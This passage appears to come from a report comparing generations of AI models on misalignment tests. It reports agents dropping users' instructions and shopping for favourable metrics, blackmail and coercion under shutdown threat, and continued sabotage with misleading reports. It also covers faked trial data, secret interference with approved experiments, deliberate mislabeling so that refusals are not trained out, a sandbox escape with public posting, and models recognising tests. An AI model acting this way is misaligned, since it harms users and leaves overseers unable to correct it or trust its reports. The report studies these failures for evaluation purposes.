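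Agents that reached a truce did not always defer to a person. In many of the successful runs, they cleaned up their hostile code, explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene. In several Mythos 5 runs, however, the agents held a contest to see which language ran the program best. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents accepted defeat and dropped their users' instructions.

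An essay on the experiment, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, points out that under an agreement among the agents, two of the three users lost what they had asked for. These runs succeed if the aim is to end the conflict but fail if the aim is for people to decide what happens to their own program, and the 98% figure doesn't distinguish between these aims.

According to the essay, the 98% figure doesn't predict what would happen at work, because the researchers deliberately created the conflict, gave the agents administrator powers and tested only Claude models. An orchestrator with the power to choose one language at the start would have prevented the conflict. The experiment is good evidence that newer Claude models are better at ending a conflict, but weaker evidence that they leave the decision to their users.

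### Fewer destructive actions and no blackmail

The evidence on destructive actions is stronger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a test in which an agent takes over a half-finished job that is hard to complete without damaging something. The agent is short of time and has nobody to ask. It fails if it does something destructive or gives up before looking properly for a safe way to continue.

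Mythos Preview did something destructive in 0.3% of runs and gave up too easily in another 0.5%. It did better on both measures than Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so it wasn't avoiding damage by giving up more often.

Because another model simulated the computer systems in that test, Anthropic also ran one using real Claude Code sessions. It took sessions in which an agent had done something destructive, cut each one off just before the destructive action, and had Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 choose what to do next. Mythos Preview chose a destructive action less often, though the size of the difference depended heavily on which model had produced the original session.

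Claude models have also stopped blackmailing people in the shutdown test that Claude 4 failed in 2025. According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) has scored zero on Anthropic's tests of this kind.

Newer models did worse on some other measures. Outside testers gave Mythos Preview sessions in which an agent had already begun to undermine AI safety research, and let the model continue from there. An early version continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, what it told people differed from its reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6.

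Andon Labs, which tests agents in simulated businesses, found an earlier version of Mythos Preview more aggressive than Opus 4.6. Each agent was told that it would be shut down unless it was among the most profitable. The Mythos agent made a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut off those supplies to dictate the competitor's prices.

Mythos 5, the next Mythos model, didn't continue the overall improvement either. Anthropic rated its alignment as roughly level with Opus 4.8's and slightly behind Mythos Preview's. Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a task, and Anthropic's analysis of its internal workings indicated that it represented these actions as out of bounds.

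### Breaking rules to meet a target

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025), since updated with models from 2026, compares generations of models from several developers. It uses 40 scenarios in which an agent is under pressure to reach a target and could break a rule to do so. In one, the agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 are eligible. An agent built on MiniMax M2.7 called another 25 patients' test results "data entry errors" and replaced them with invented results.

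The table shows the share of runs in which each agent deliberately broke a rule. Every model faced the same scenarios.

| Model family | Older and newer version | Older | Newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 and 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% |
| GPT | 5.1 and 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, small | 3-30B and 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 and 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 and 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% |
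| GLM | 4.6 and 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% |
| MiniMax | M2 and M2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% |
| Qwen, large | 3-Max and 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 and 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% |

The rate fell in five families and rose in four. Only the increases for Grok and GPT were clearly larger than chance would explain. Violations by GLM, MiniMax and Gemini did become less severe. Developers have since released newer models in several of these families, so the table is better evidence about whether upgrades reliably help than about which model to use today.

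Results from one scenario can also be a poor predictor of results in another. The tested models manipulated data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal article but in only 4.5% when preparing a grant application, although the two tasks were nearly identical.

### New failures in the summer of 2026

A model can pass earlier tests and still fail in situations they didn't cover. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for such failures in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment its team has approved and might interfere with it. In another, the agent works for a founder who is hiding a payment to himself, and the agent might alter the company's records. In a third, the agent believes its employer is publishing a misleading safety claim and might send confidential information to outsiders.

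The table shows how many of 20 runs ended in each kind of misconduct.

| Model | Interfered with the experiment | Altered records | Leaked information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 17 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 13 | 0 |

Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.6 in all three scenarios. It was not clearly better than the older Opus 4.5, because 20 runs are too few to tell a count of 5 from a count of 8. The Claude and GPT models that interfered with the experiment told the team what they had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11 of them, in one case by making the experiment do nothing while its report described a successful run.

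More deference would not have prevented all of these failures, because the agents that altered records were obeying a dishonest founder. In other runs of that scenario, GPT-5.5 discovered the fraud and, after the founder had told it to stop taking actions, warned investors from his laptop. Lynch and colleagues argue that it should have openly declined to help further. An agent that does so takes no part in the fraud and leaves the next decision to people.

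The most worrying new result for monitoring comes from a test in which models labelled transcripts of other agents refusing, for ethical reasons, to do what their operators wanted. The correct label was "non-compliant". Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time when told that developers would use the "non-compliant" label to train such refusals out of future models, but only 16.7% of the time when told that they would use the "compliant" label for this instead.

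Newer Claude models were no better on this test. Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label 62.2% of the time, and Opus 4.8 did so 74.4% of the time. An explicit option to decline reduced the rate to 4.4% for Mythos Preview and 16.7% for Opus 4.8, so the models still sometimes gave a false answer when they could have refused openly.

Lynch and colleagues chose refusals that Claude models were likely to approve of, so the much lower rate for GPT-5.5 (11.1%) doesn't show that it is a more honest judge in general. They also developed their other scenarios by trying them on particular models, so a low count for some other model may mean only that nobody found a version of the scenario that would trigger the behavior in it.

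### Capability, training or recognised tests

A newer model could behave better on a test because it is more capable, because it was trained to behave that way, or because it detects that it is being tested.

Greater capability probably helped in the fight over three languages. Anthropic attributes the worst escalation by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to their failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do, and a model that reasons better should make that mistake less often.

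But in most of the violations in these benchmarks, the model seems to have understood the rule it broke, and making models better at understanding rules won't help much in such cases. In the runs by Lee and colleagues with a persistent harness, 98.3% of violations of a documented rule came after the rule had appeared in the agent's context. In 87 of the 98 violations they examined closely, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. When Li and colleagues had models judge their own violations afterwards, the models recognised between 61% and 96% of them as unethical.

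The best evidence for the effect of training comes from an experiment that used the same starting model throughout. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its values reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these to about 1%.

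Training on a very different set of examples, in which the AI advises a person with an ethical dilemma, worked as well with a twenty-eighth of the text and improved behaviour more on a broader set of tests. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on cases that closely resembled the blackmail test. That model almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A perfect score may therefore show only that the developer has fixed the behaviour in that test.

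OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, which it described at release as its most capable broadly deployed model, show a similar pattern. In a version of ExploitGym designed to tempt agents to misbehave, misbehaviour fell from 55.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for Astra. In more realistic work environments, it fell only by a factor of two or three. In simulated coding sessions, serious misbehaviour was about half as common as with Sol, while milder misbehaviour was about as common as before. In UK AISI's simulations, Astra still attacked open-source software suppliers. Training aimed at the ExploitGym failures would explain why Astra improved most there, but Astra may also recognise such an artificial test more easily.

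An invented example shows how much a comparison between models can be distorted when they recognise tests. Suppose an older model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves 10% of the time when it thinks the situation is real. It will misbehave in 2% of all tests. A newer model with the same habits that recognises 95% of tests will misbehave in 0.5%, so it will look four times safer even though an operator would see no improvement.

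Real models show some of this effect. Lynch and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. After testing Astra, Apollo Research concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment because it recognised tests more often, according to Transformer.

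A greater ability to spot tests is unlikely to account for all the difference in conduct between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. When outside testers asked models to tell real sessions from imitations, Mythos Preview was right 78% of the time and Opus 4.6 76%, although Mythos Preview mentioned the possibility of a test more often without being asked. A model may also misbehave even when it suspects a test. In 12 of the 20 runs with the disputed experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro said it might be in a test, and in seven of those 12 it secretly sabotaged the experiment.

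Real work is the best test of whether newer models stop, ask and defer more. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents while its staff were using Mythos Preview, nearly all of them with earlier versions of the model. It then changed the training with those incidents in mind, and believes the final model is greatly improved. This reported improvement came during the development of a single model, which suggests that it came more from training than from a general gain in capability.

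Even the earlier versions were less likely than Opus 4.6 to take unwanted actions, but they could do more harm. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of an isolated computer and message the researcher. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. A weaker model might have been just as willing to post those details but unable to break out.

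eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra is more likely than Sol to respect restrictions but that its reasoning is harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* states that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

The ticket company could check an upgrade by keeping copies of past jobs in which an agent should have stopped or asked, along with similar jobs in which it was right to continue. It could then run the old and new models on both sets in the same harness. Jobs from its own records would also be harder for a model to recognise as tests. But even if the new model stopped correctly in all 20 jobs where it should have, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%.
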